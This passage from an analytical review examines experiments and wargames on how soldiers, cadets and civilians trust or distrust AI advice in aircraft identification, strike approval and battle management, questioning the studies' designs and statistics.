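Even if cadets did refuse to switch to the AI's answer, that would be weak evidence of bias, because the AI was right only half the time and a cadet who was right in 77% of rounds would do best never to switch. Researchers need a more reliable system to test whether military personnel distrust AI they should follow, or a different comparison, like the one in two Israeli experiments summarized in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

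### How well tested, or how human?

Cadets responded more to whether the adviser was described as extensively tested than to whether it was described as an AI or a human, which may be the most useful result for understanding officers' trust. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still being tested, but at nearly the same rate for AI advice (6.5%) and human advice (6.1%). Among the matched public, switching hardly depended on testing (11.7% against 11.4%) and was slightly more common with AI advice (12.1%) than with human advice (11.1%). All these rates are about half of those in Kahn and colleagues' own summary tables, for reasons they don't explain, so the comparisons are more informative than the rates themselves.

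The cadets' responses are evidence against a general resistance to machines, at least for this task. If they objected to taking advice from software, they should have switched their answers less often for an algorithm than for an analyst with the same training, and they did not. But this is not a demanding test, because the cadet made the final identification and nobody in the survey fired at the aircraft. An officer could refuse on principle to let a machine choose whom to kill and still accept its help in identifying an aircraft.

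The experiment also gives little sign that cadets deferred to machines in particular. The published error count covers only AI advice. Since cadets switched about as often for human advice as for AI advice, their 20 errors may reflect a willingness to listen to advice of any kind. The advice may not have caused some of these errors, because people sometimes change their minds when they get a second chance to answer. Participants in the control version had no second chance, so the experiment can't show how often this happened.

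Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' greater reliance on the "extensively tested" adviser as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it was a sensible response to the information the cadets had. But that adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so the description that increased their reliance had nothing to do with its performance. The worry for military buyers is that officers may rely more on a poor system if its supplier says it has been thoroughly tested.

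The public also responded more to testing than the matched sample suggests. In the full nine-country survey, people were significantly more likely to switch when the adviser had undergone extensive testing. When the adviser was an AI, testing had the clearest effect on people with above-average trust in AI and little effect on those with below-average trust. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that evidence of testing matters only once someone is open to the technology.

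In the matched West Point comparison, attitudes to AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. A larger experiment, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, did find such a link. When 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labelling data, those with more favourable attitudes to AI were less likely to correct its mistakes. People also made fewer corrections when correcting took more effort. The West Point comparison may have had too few errors to detect a modest effect of attitudes.

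### Were the cadets just better at the task?

Kahn and colleagues tentatively attribute the cadets' results to military education and AI training. The cadets' skill at identifying aircraft is at least as plausible an explanation. During practice, the cadets identified aircraft correctly 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the public. People who can see that an aircraft is friendly have little reason to change their answer when an adviser calls it hostile, regardless of what they know about AI.

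Results from the wider public support this explanation. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who got every practice round wrong switched answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% of those who got every round right. Among people with poor scores, how well the AI had been tested made no difference. Those with the best scores switched about 20% of the time when the AI had been extensively tested and 16% when it was still in testing. Civilians who were good at the task therefore behaved much like the cadets, switching less overall and paying attention to testing.

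The gap between cadets and the public remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a poor measure of skill. If everyone in the matched public sample had guessed, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.22. The actual standard deviation was 0.25, so most of the differences between their scores could have been luck. Adjusting for such a noisy score removes only part of the effect of skill, and the rest can look like an effect of attending West Point.

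The cadets may also have tried harder than the civilians, for whom the task was just another online survey. The cadets' bonus rewarded finishing, not accuracy, but they had other reasons to care about identifying enemy aircraft, and the director of their course had invited them. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that a lack of incentive to check the advice explains much of the apparent automation bias in the studies it collected. Nine of those studies found the bias and four did not. Evidence of it was much weaker in studies where experts did tasks that matched their real work, which included all four that found none. Many of the other studies used online workers who had no stake in the task and gained by finishing quickly.

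If effort explains the gap, the cadets' results would be encouraging evidence about people who take a task seriously, but weak evidence about what West Point taught them. Paying both groups for correct answers would be a simple way to test whether effort is the cause.

### Three years and nine countries

The public did the task in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and ChatGPT was released in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the time gap does not matter because identifying an aircraft requires no technical knowledge and the average person still knows little about AI.

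Kahn and colleagues are probably right that the task was no easier in 2025. But young people with a university education are among those most likely to have used chatbots, and they may have learned from experience that a confident answer can be wrong. A similar group of civilians might therefore have followed bad advice less often in 2025 than in 2022. They might also have followed it more often, since Horowitz and Kahn theorise that people who learn a little about AI rely on it more. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of the cadets' greater AI background must come from the passage of time, so some of the difference in behaviour probably does too.

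It is unclear where the cadets belong on the curve relating AI background to reliance. Their average background score was 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the matched public. Kahn and colleagues place them further along the curve, towards good calibration. The raw data from 2022 are consistent with this, since switching peaked at a score of around 0.2 and then declined. But the fitted curve peaks at about 0.42, almost exactly the cadets' average, which would make them the most inclined to follow an AI. The two studies also weighted the parts of the score differently, so their scores may not be comparable. In the matched comparison, AI background did not predict errors, but that analysis tested only for a linear relationship.

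The cadets and civilians also differed in nationality. The cadets attended an American academy, while the 702 civilians came from nine countries, including China, Russia and Japan. If the countries contributed equally, only about 78 of the civilians were American. The published adjustments don't include nationality, so it might explain some of the apparent difference between cadets and civilians. The cadets were also more likely than the civilians to be men (72% against 43%) and to have a scientific or technical education (59% against 36%). The analysis did adjust for sex, and for technical education as part of AI background.

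Repeating the survey with American students in the same year as the cadets would remove both the time gap and the difference in nationality. It would be cheap because the task already exists.

### The errors it couldn't detect

The experiment couldn't test errors of omission, because participants who received no advice moved straight to the next aircraft and had nothing to overlook.

This limits what the results say about air defence and surveillance, where an officer may have to watch many objects while software flags the ones that need attention. A cadet who is good at rejecting a wrong label might still fail to examine an aircraft that the software never flagged. To test this, researchers could show cadets a screen with a dozen aircraft and software that marks the hostile ones but occasionally misses one. They could then compare how many hostile aircraft cadets miss with and without the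 software.

The scoring also treated the two kinds of wrong identification as equally bad. If cadets were especially reluctant to relabel a friendly aircraft as hostile, that would be a sign of good judgement, but the published totals combine the two directions, so it's unclear whether this happened.

### Can cadets be trained?

Kahn and colleagues tested cadets once, after they had spent years at West Point, and compared them with different people. They did not train anyone to evaluate AI, and they say they can't prove that the cadets' education caused the difference. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reported the results as good news about training, but its headline goes beyond what the experiment tested.

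Horowitz was more cautious. He told Defense One that the results suggest training to reduce automation bias "could be effective", but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets took the test at the end of West Point's 2024–25 academic year, which had the theme "The Human and the Machine". Soldiers who have never been taught about the limits of AI might do worse. A year of such discussion may also have taught the cadets how to give good answers on a survey about AI, and they might be less careful in a busy command post.

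Defense One also made the experiment sound closer to everyday use of AI than it was. It described the error as trusting "a mistaken chatbot", but the adviser was a single line of text with an identification and the amount of testing the adviser had undergone. Participants couldn't question it or ask for its reasons. The article also said that about twice as many cadets as members of the public worried about the dangers of AI. The figures, 36.2 and 16.2, are net agreement scores, meaning the percentage who agree minus the percentage who disagree. A group in which 58% agree and 22% disagree scores 36, and one in which 48% agree and 32% disagree scores 16, although the share who agree is only about a fifth higher in the first group.

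Only a randomized trial could show that training works. West Point could randomly choose half of the cadets in the course to attend a session on checking machine advice before the test. The rest would attend it afterwards. The two groups would have the same background on average, so researchers could attribute a difference in errors to the session.

Such a trial would need a different mix of rounds. In the existing design, each cadet saw wrong AI advice in only about one easier round, which is why there were so few errors to analyse. If untrained cadets follow wrong AI advice 8% of the time and the session halves this to 4%, researchers would need about 550 rounds of wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If every cadet had ten easier rounds with AI advice, half of it wrong, that would take 110 cadets per group, or somewhat more because errors by the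 same person tend to be correlated. This is close to the number who took part in 2025.

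## Experiments on approving strikes recommended by AI

The West Point cadets only had to identify an aircraft, but other researchers have asked soldiers and cadets to approve or carry out simulated attacks. The results seem to conflict. Israeli personnel approved fewer strikes when AI supplied the intelligence. Australian cadets did about as well whether the labels on their screens were true or false. In two other experiments, a machine's advice changed people's decisions about whether to attack.

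### A replica of a targeting system

The largest of these studies is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July. According to the abstract, which Schneier on Security reprinted, they rebuilt the interface and functions of a real military targeting system. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, more than eight times the number of cadets who took part at West Point.

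*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a University of Haifa project description, explains the basic design, in which participants assess intelligence about a target from either AI or human analysts in a simulated scenario. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because of AI's limitations and doubts about who is accountable for its errors.

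In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Shereshevsky (2026) says participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The difference was greatest when the strike was likely to cause a lot of collateral damage (incidental harm to civilians and their property). He and his colleagues call this algorithm aversion and found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

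Neither the abstract nor the essay includes approval rates, so the gap could be small or very large. The abstract describes the participants only as Israeli military personnel, which could mean conscripts, reservists or colonels. An officer who has approved real strikes might react differently from a soldier who has never seen a targeting system.

### Does a lower approval rate mean aversion?

Approving fewer AI-recommended strikes is a mistake only if the rejected strikes deserved approval. Suppose officers review 100 strikes proposed by analysts and 100 proposed by AI software. In each set, 70 are on real military targets and 30 are on misidentified places. The table uses invented figures to show two ways officers could approve 68 of the analysts' strikes but only 55 of the software's.

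| Source of the proposal | Real targets approved (of 70) | Misidentified targets approved (of 30) | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human analysts | 56 | 12 | 68 |
| AI, first possibility | 49 | 6 | 55 |
| AI, second possibility | 42 | 13 | 55 |

If the officers approve 49 real targets and 6 misidentified ones, their suspicion of the AI halves the number of mistaken strikes. If they approve 42 real targets and 13 misidentified ones, they reject many more good strikes and still make one more mistaken strike than they would with human analysts. They would then show both algorithm aversion and a little automation bias. A researcher who recorded only total approvals would see the same 13-point gap in both cases.

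The experiment could distinguish these possibilities only if some recommendations were wrong, and neither the abstract nor the essay mentions any that were. If every recommendation was sound, the experiment compared two sources of advice and couldn't show whether participants follow bad advice. "No automation bias" would then mean only that participants weren't more willing to approve a strike because AI had recommended it.

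The gap also does not show how closely participants checked the AI's proposals. For example, they could have approved 95% of strikes proposed by human analysts and 90% of those proposed by AI, which would show an aversion to AI even though they came close to rubber-stamping its proposals. The experiment is therefore compatible with reports that operators in Gaza approved targets from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds.

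### Why expected civilian harm might widen the gap

The effect of collateral damage could mean that officers object on principle to machines deciding who dies, since such officers should object most when many people may die. It could also appear if officers only think that AI is slightly less accurate.

The law of war prohibits attacks in which the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. As a rough model, let *V* be the value of destroying the target, *C* the expected harm to civilians, measured on the same scale, and *p* the probability that the target is real. The expected harm to civilians is the same whether or not the target is real, so the strike is worthwhile only if *pV* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*V*.

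Suppose an officer believes that human analysts are right 90% of the time and the AI 85% of the time. If the expected civilian harm is 30% of the target's value, she approves strikes from both sources. If it is 87%, she approves only those from human analysts. The five-point difference therefore affects her decisions only when expected harm is high. Across many officers with different beliefs, the gap in approval rates between the two sources would widen more gradually as expected harm rose. This gap could arise even if none of them objected to machines as such, although their beliefs would be mistaken if the AI were in fact as accurate as the analysts.

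The pattern could also arise because the same proportional cut in the odds lowers a percentage less when it starts near 100% than when it starts near 50%. Suppose participants approve 95% of low-harm strikes and 50% of high-harm strikes when human analysts recommend them. If attributing a strike to AI always cut the odds of approval by a third, approval would fall by about 2 points, to 93%, for low-harm strikes and by 10 points, to 40%, for high-harm strikes.

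The Israeli result is evidence against the common worry that people will leave hard decisions to a machine to reduce their own guilt if things go wrong. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe this as "moral buffering" in their study of Australian cadets. If it were the strongest influence, the Israeli participants should have relied on AI most when civilians were at risk, but they relied on it least then. Perhaps they felt that a human analyst could share the blame in a way that software can't.

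Even strong aversion to AI might do little to limit the number of strikes. Shereshevsky argues, on theoretical grounds, that the speed and scale at which AI produces lawful targets are a more serious risk than automation bias. Armed forces have no legal duty to attack every lawful target, and in the past they often lacked the capacity to do so. He imagines human analysts who find 100 targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 80% of the analysts' targets and only 40% of the AI's, they would still approve 7,300 of the AI's targets a year, compared with 80 of the analysts'.

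### What more information changed

Participants' preference for human analysts weakened when they saw more of the information behind a recommendation. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features reduced algorithm aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. Shereshevsky goes further, writing that more detailed information "eliminated the gap between the groups".

Both statements could be true if a small gap remained that the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance. Suppose that each experiment had about 1,000 participants, that half of them saw AI recommendations, and that each made one decision, with approval rates near 50%. The margin of error for the gap would be:

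1.96 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) = 0.062

A true gap of 5 points would then often go undetected. If each participant judged several strikes, the margin would probably be smaller.

It matters whether the researchers randomly assigned the extra information within one experiment. A commenter on Schneier on Security, citing figures in the paper, wrote that both experiments compared AI with human analysts and that the second showed "three points of source data" for each strike. If this second-hand description is accurate, and everyone in the second experiment saw the source data while nobody in the first did, the effect of information comes from comparing two experiments rather than from random assignment within one.

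That would make it less certain, because the people in the second experiment might have trusted AI more from the start, or events in the war might have changed attitudes in between. Chance is also a bigger problem, because each gap has its own margin of error. Under the same assumptions, the margin of error for the change in the gap would be about 9 points. A fall from 10 points to 3 could therefore be due to chance, even though the first gap would be statistically significant and the second would not.

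A smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement, either. Participants may have approved more AI strikes, or they may have looked at the evidence behind the human analysts' strikes and approved fewer of those. To show that information improves judgement, researchers would need to include cases in which it reveals a mistake, such as phone records that place the suspect in another town. If participants approved more strikes in those cases too, the information would be making them more compliant. The software's designers also choose what to display, so an officer may see the facts in favour of a strike but not those against it.

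Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a strict form of principled resistance. Someone who rejects machine advice however good it is shouldn't be persuaded by seeing the evidence, because the advice still came from a machine and the person approving the strike was just as responsible for it. An officer might reply that she objects only to approving a strike she can't check for herself, but then she should also object when a human analyst refuses to show his evidence.

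### Australian cadets and false labels

The Australian experiments did include wrong advice. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues published the full report. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) is a shorter article by the same team. Both describe the same 81 trainee officers, so the article isn't independent confirmation of the report.

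The participants came from all three services and had finished at least a year at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Only four had combat experience. Each played a gunner protecting a patrol from 500 metres away with a remote-controlled weapon. Civilians in the area also carried weapons, and the participants could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In one set, a man came out of a cabin and produced either a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The cadet could click a mouse to shoot or let the clip finish. Some clips had labels like those of Athena AI, a commercial system that identifies people and objects on a screen, and the researchers made some of the labels wrong. The labels didn't tell the cadets to shoot, so the experiment tested how they responded to machine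 identification more than to a recommended strike.

In August 2024, 54 cadets watched clear footage, and the labels made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the cadets could see too well to need help, so they darkened and blurred the footage and tested another 27 cadets in September. The labels again made no significant difference. The table shows how often cadets made the correct decision.

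| Label on the screen | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |

These results appear to cover both sets of clips, because they average to the totals for both sets, 77.6% and 69.4%. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, however, present them as results for the rifle-and-camera clips alone.

These experiments were too small to rule out a modest effect. The 54 cadets made 648 decisions, or about 216 with each kind of label, so the difference between correct and wrong labels has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, or about 12 for the blurred footage. West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice in roughly 8% of the easier rounds. If wrong labels had misled the Australians just as often, the researchers could easily have missed the effect.

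### Confident and wrong

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets gave the labels little weight because they trusted what they saw. That seems right, but they often misjudged it. The camera had an unusual shape, and many cadets mistook it for a weapon. When a man in military clothing had a wrong label, cadets had a 94% chance of deciding correctly if he held a rifle and a 32% chance if he held a camera, according to the researchers' statistical model. In the blurred footage, the chance with the camera was 20%.

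Here a correct label could have prevented a wrongful shooting. But by the model's coefficients, replacing the wrong label with a correct one would change the 32% to about 35% and the 20% to about 16%, and neither change is distinguishable from chance. The ease of the task explains why labels didn't matter in the clips with a phone or gun, where cadets were usually right, but not why labels didn't help with the camera.

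Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also conclude that cadets hesitated to shoot. They say that in clear footage cadets were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire, but 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. The design called for each action to be correct in half of the clips, so these figures would imply an overall accuracy of about 82.5%, not the 77.6% they report.

The numbers make more sense as shares of the decisions that cadets actually made, so that 96.1% of decisions to hold fire were correct and 68.9% of shots were. If *s* is the share of clips in which cadets fired, then:

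0.689*s* + 0.961(1 − *s*) = 0.776

This gives *s* = 0.68. Cadets fired in about two thirds of the clear clips, though shooting was warranted in only half, and they shot about four in ten of the people who posed no threat. The same calculation suggests that in the blurred footage they shot about half of the people who posed no threat. This fits the model's results for the camera and means that the cadets were too quick to shoot.

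After each clip, the researchers also asked participants whether they felt they had made the right decision. Participants were very confident, even those who were wrong, so they would have had little reason to consult a label. Their confidence was higher with the blurred footage than with the clear footage.

These results don't prove that the cadets were wrong to disregard the software. Half the labels were wrong, so a cadet who ignored them all lost nothing on average. The researchers had also warned the cadets that the labels could be wrong, and many said they stopped trusting the AI after spotting its first mistake. This resembles the loss of confidence that Dietvorst and colleagues found in civilians, but with labels this poor, it was justified. As at West Point, the system was too unreliable for the experiment to test for algorithm aversion.

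The cadets' own accounts of the labels didn't match their decisions. Of those who saw blurred footage, 45.2% said a wrong label had affected their decision negatively, and 37.7% said a correct one had affected it positively. About a third said the labels had no effect, compared with about half of those who saw clear footage. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues infer that people rely more on labels when they can't see well, but accuracy in the blurred clips was slightly higher with wrong labels than with correct ones. The cadets may have meant that wrong labels were annoying or distracting.

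### Advice about acceptable risk

In an experiment by Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk to civilians. They made these decisions without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases.

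The difference in tasks may explain why these cadets were influenced and the Australians apparently weren't. The Australians had to judge whether a man was holding a camera or a rifle, and they thought they could see which it was. But an operator can't tell by looking how much risk to civilians is acceptable. People may give more weight to another opinion, even a machine's, when they can't find the answer themselves.

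Testing an AI that sometimes advises restraint would also help interpret the Israeli result. A person who rejects an AI's proposal to strike might distrust AI or might just be reluctant to kill civilians on uncertain evidence. Someone who distrusts AI should also discount its advice to hold fire, while someone who is only cautious should readily accept that advice. An experiment in which AI and human analysts both recommended strikes in some cases and restraint in others could separate these explanations.

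Salatino and colleagues also studied the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. Cadets reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI, as moral buffering would predict, but an indirect measure of agency rose in the morally difficult cases. Feeling less responsible isn't the same as being careless, but it could become a problem if armed forces rely on officers' sense of responsibility to make them check the AI.

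### Why did people elsewhere defer to random advice?

The clearest contrast with the Israeli study is *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues. Civilian participants in a drone simulation briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images without its marking, identified it from memory as an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their judgement, which made their decisions considerably less accurate.

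The table compares the main experiments.

| Study | Participants | What the machine provided | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Intelligence for a strike | AI and human sources |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian cadets | Labels on video, half of them wrong | Correct, wrong and no labels |
| Salatino and colleagues | Cadets | Aggressive or conservative input | Decisions with and without AI |
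| Holbrook and colleagues | Civilians | Random agreement or disagreement | Decisions before and after advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 West Point cadets and 702 civilians | Identification, half of them wrong | Answers before and after AI or human advice |

The choice of participants probably explains some of the difference. Assuming people switched only when the adviser contradicted them, young civilians in the aircraft task switched in roughly 46% of disagreements and cadets in roughly 28%. The civilians in the drone simulation therefore behaved much like other civilians. But military training can't fully explain the difference, since Salatino and colleagues found that AI influenced cadets too.

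High stakes alone don't explain the conflicting results either. Participants in the drone simulation believed they were deciding whether to kill in the scenario, and they still deferred to the robot. But all of these deaths were imaginary, and only the Israeli experiments are known to have shown that the difference in how people treat AI and human advice grows as expected civilian harm rises. Varying the number of bystanders in the drone simulation would show whether people become less willing to reverse a decision when more lives are at risk.

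The order of judgement and advice may matter. Someone who answers and then hears a robot disagree is told directly that she may be wrong and gets to decide again. The Australians saw the label while they were still watching and could overlook it. But the West Point cadets also answered before hearing advice and seldom switched, so this order doesn't always produce deference.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Holbrook and colleagues measured whether people change their minds when a machine disagrees, while the Israeli researchers measured whether people treat a machine differently from a human. If participants reversed 60% of their decisions when an AI disagreed and 75% when a human analyst did, the same decisions would show heavy deference to AI on the first measure and a preference for humans on the second.

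The remaining difference between the studies may depend on how sure people felt. In the drone simulation, participants had to rely on a fading memory of an image, whereas the Australians could watch the person for up to 20 seconds and were confident in what they saw. The aircraft task fits this explanation, because civilians with poor practice scores switched more often than those with good ones. If the explanation is right, AI advice will mislead officers most easily when they are unsure and most need help, and will be least likely to correct them when they are confident but wrong. None of these studies tested this directly, but researchers could do so by asking participants to rate their confidence before giving them the advice.

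Most of these tasks also gave people only two choices. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, raises a similar objection to earlier laboratory research on robots and morality, which mostly used dilemmas with no intermediate option. An officer who doubts a proposed strike can often ask for another drone pass, wait until the street is empty or choose a smaller bomb. If an experiment offers only approval or rejection, an officer who wants another look has to reject the strike, and the researchers may count her as averse to the algorithm.

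## Wargames and staff exercises with AI

Wargames are closer to how a headquarters works than most of the strike experiments are, because players can choose among many responses, argue with colleagues and deal with the consequences in the next turn. Three American crisis games from around 2023 dealt with AI, but none gave players machine advice that they could follow or ignore. The US Air Force gave its personnel working AI tools in three exercises in 2025. It published figures on the quality of the tools' plans, but not on how often people accepted the bad ones.

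### Players who faced a rival's AI

In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two crisis games with 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the players acted as the leaders of Green State, a fictional nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with Purple State, a nuclear rival.

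CSIS randomly split the players into two groups. One knew how far Purple State had built AI into its armed forces and government, while the other knew only that it had some AI. Everything else was the same, including Purple State's moves, which CSIS had scripted to worsen the crisis in each of three rounds.

Knowing more about the rival's AI made little measurable difference. In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, and the two groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of response they chose or how severe they were. They also did not differ significantly in which parts of Purple State's military network they attacked later, or in how they rated the risk of nuclear war. But in the last round, after Purple State had launched widespread conventional strikes, players who did not know the extent of its AI hit back harder, while those who did preferred limited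 strikes.

The sample was too small to conclude much from either result. With about 15 people in each group, the games could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation, which is a large effect. Even that estimate assumes the players decided independently, but each group discussed the crisis in its own room, where one persuasive person could have changed several answers. CSIS also made several comparisons, so a single significant result could be due to chance. It acknowledges that it needs more observations, yet presents the lack of a difference in the first round as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

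The games did not measure deference to AI, because Green State's players had no AI adviser. CSIS argues that the risk probably lies more in how people interact with algorithms during a crisis than in the algorithms themselves, but its games could not test this. CSIS also thinks senior leaders are unlikely to hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis. The players' discussions fit that view, since they focused on the intentions of the rival's human leaders and wanted diplomats to prevent misunderstandings, but the players had no algorithm to hand decisions to.

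### Players with an AI weapon of their own

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, varied the players' own AI. Their game, developed at Stanford University, had 48 teams made up of 214 participants from military, intelligence, government and academic backgrounds. Each team played senior officials advising the US president during a confrontation with China near Taiwan. Chinese militia boats were manoeuvring dangerously close to an American aircraft carrier group, which had a new AI system that could identify threats and fire on them.

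The teams recommended rules for using the system. They could let the AI choose targets and fire, leave both to humans, or use the AI for decision support, with the AI choosing targets and a human deciding whether to fire. They could also order the ships to hold fire under various conditions. This was the only one of the three crisis games in which players had to say how much they would rely on AI decision support.

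Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied how often the system had assessed threats correctly in tests (70–85% or 95–99%) and how much training its crew had (basic or extensive). Neither had a statistically significant effect on the human teams' choices.

This may reflect principled resistance, or it may mean that trust was poorly calibrated, since the less accurate system made at least three times as many errors. But there were only about 24 teams at each level of accuracy. Even if greater accuracy had doubled the share of teams that let the AI choose targets, from 30% to 60%, a game of this size would have failed to detect the increase about four times in ten.

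The scenario also gave teams a good reason to pay little attention to the AI's accuracy. The president had told them to avoid escalating the crisis, and sinking a Chinese boat could escalate it even if the AI had correctly identified the boat as a threat. Caution about the consequences, rather than principled resistance, might therefore lead a team to want a human to decide when to fire, however well the system had done in tests.

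In the second half of the game, teams learned that the president had used the weapon, regardless of what they had recommended, and that it had not performed as intended and had killed Chinese militia members. The menu of responses covered diplomacy, sanctions, cyber operations and military action, but it had no option to restrict the weapon or keep using it, so teams could raise the subject only in their written plans. With those options, researchers could have tested whether experts lose confidence in a machine after seeing it fail, as civilians did in the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues.

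Lamparth and colleagues designed the study mainly to compare human teams with teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, language models that newer ones have since overtaken. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the game's 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Teams simulated by GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than human teams to let the AI weapon choose targets while a human controlled the firing. But the game had no correct answer, so this difference does not show that the humans were too wary.

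The simulations also suggest that researchers could not have substituted these models for officers in studies of trust. When Lamparth and colleagues described every player on a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath, the simulated teams' choices did not change significantly. The models were therefore unlikely to reflect subtler differences, such as those between a cadet and a colonel.

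### Human and AI councils in the same crisis

In December 2023 George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a game based on the Stanford scenario. Nine people played senior officials on the US National Security Council, and GPT-4 played the same nine roles on a second council (Jaffer and Jones, *Artificial Instinct*, 2024). Institute staff played China and responded to each council separately over three turns.

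The human council was much more forceful than GPT-4. It authorised lethal force, if necessary, to reach a disabled American destroyer surrounded by Chinese vessels. It later ordered cyber operations, heavy sanctions and naval escorts for merchant ships. GPT-4 told the fleet to act only in self-defence and relied mostly on diplomacy and limited sanctions. China backed down against the humans but invaded two groups of small Taiwanese islands when it faced GPT-4.

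The institute ran the game only once, so the result doesn't show that the humans had the better strategy. The Americans playing China may also have responded as Americans would. Jaffer and Jones acknowledge that these players weren't fully separated from the human council's discussions, so the players may have known how determined the council was.

The game also did not show how GPT-4 would behave as an adviser in other crises. Lamparth and colleagues found that language models could be more aggressive than human players in a version of the same scenario. The two games used different instructions and options, and either difference could have changed the models' choices.

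The best evidence about deference came from a discussion after the game. GPT-4 had proposed several measures that the human players hadn't considered, including plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid, and a campaign against Chinese propaganda. The players said they would probably have considered and often adopted these measures if their staff or an AI assistant had suggested them during the game.

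Those answers suggest the players had no general objection to machine advice, though it is easy to pick out good ideas from a list afterwards, and these suggestions carried little risk. A harder test would be to give the human council GPT-4's advice to avoid a confrontation over the destroyer and see whether anyone changed their mind. Jaffer and Jones propose that future games include AI as an aid to human decision-makers. Those games would also need to test the assistant's reliability, since GPT-4 sometimes ignored parts of questions.

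### Air Force crews with working AI tools

In 2025 the Air Force held three rounds of an exercise called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, in Las Vegas. Over about two weeks, programmers from several companies and an Air Force team wrote software for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. The battle managers then tried the tools in simulated combat.

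The first round, in April 2025, covered deciding what to do about an object on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. In an Air Force account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reports that battle managers with the tools made decisions in a seventh of the time on average. The tools also generated three times as many valid solutions, with an error rate similar to that of humans.

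The same American and Canadian staff worked first without AI and then with it on a similar scenario, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from practice. Practice alone probably doesn't explain a sevenfold gain, but the Air Force could have measured the effect of practice by having half of the staff use the tools first.

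DASH 2, held that summer, tested AI tools for matching weapons to targets. The tools answered in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as humans working alone, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The department said the tools were about as accurate as humans.

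DASH 3 began in September and required complete courses of action, such as how to get a bomber to its target with the right refuelling and protection. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of human plans. Humans typically took about 19 minutes, while the AI tools took less than one.

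| Exercise | Task | Humans alone | AI tools | Reported quality of the tools' output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Deciding what action to take | Baseline | Decisions in a seventh of the time when humans used the tools | Errors on par with humans |
| DASH 2 | Matching weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Accuracy on par with humans, but some plans not fully viable |
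| DASH 3 | Producing courses of action | About 19 minutes; 48% viable | Under a minute | 97% viable for the best tool |

The speed gain depends on how it is measured. The DASH 2 times in the table come from Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the exercises, and imply that the software finished about 120 times as fast. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared options per second and put the gain at 400 times. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, put it at 16 times, apparently for the same exercise, as quoted in Collins's *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (2026). None of these figures includes a stated allowance for the time an officer needs to check the plans.

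### Plans that would not have worked

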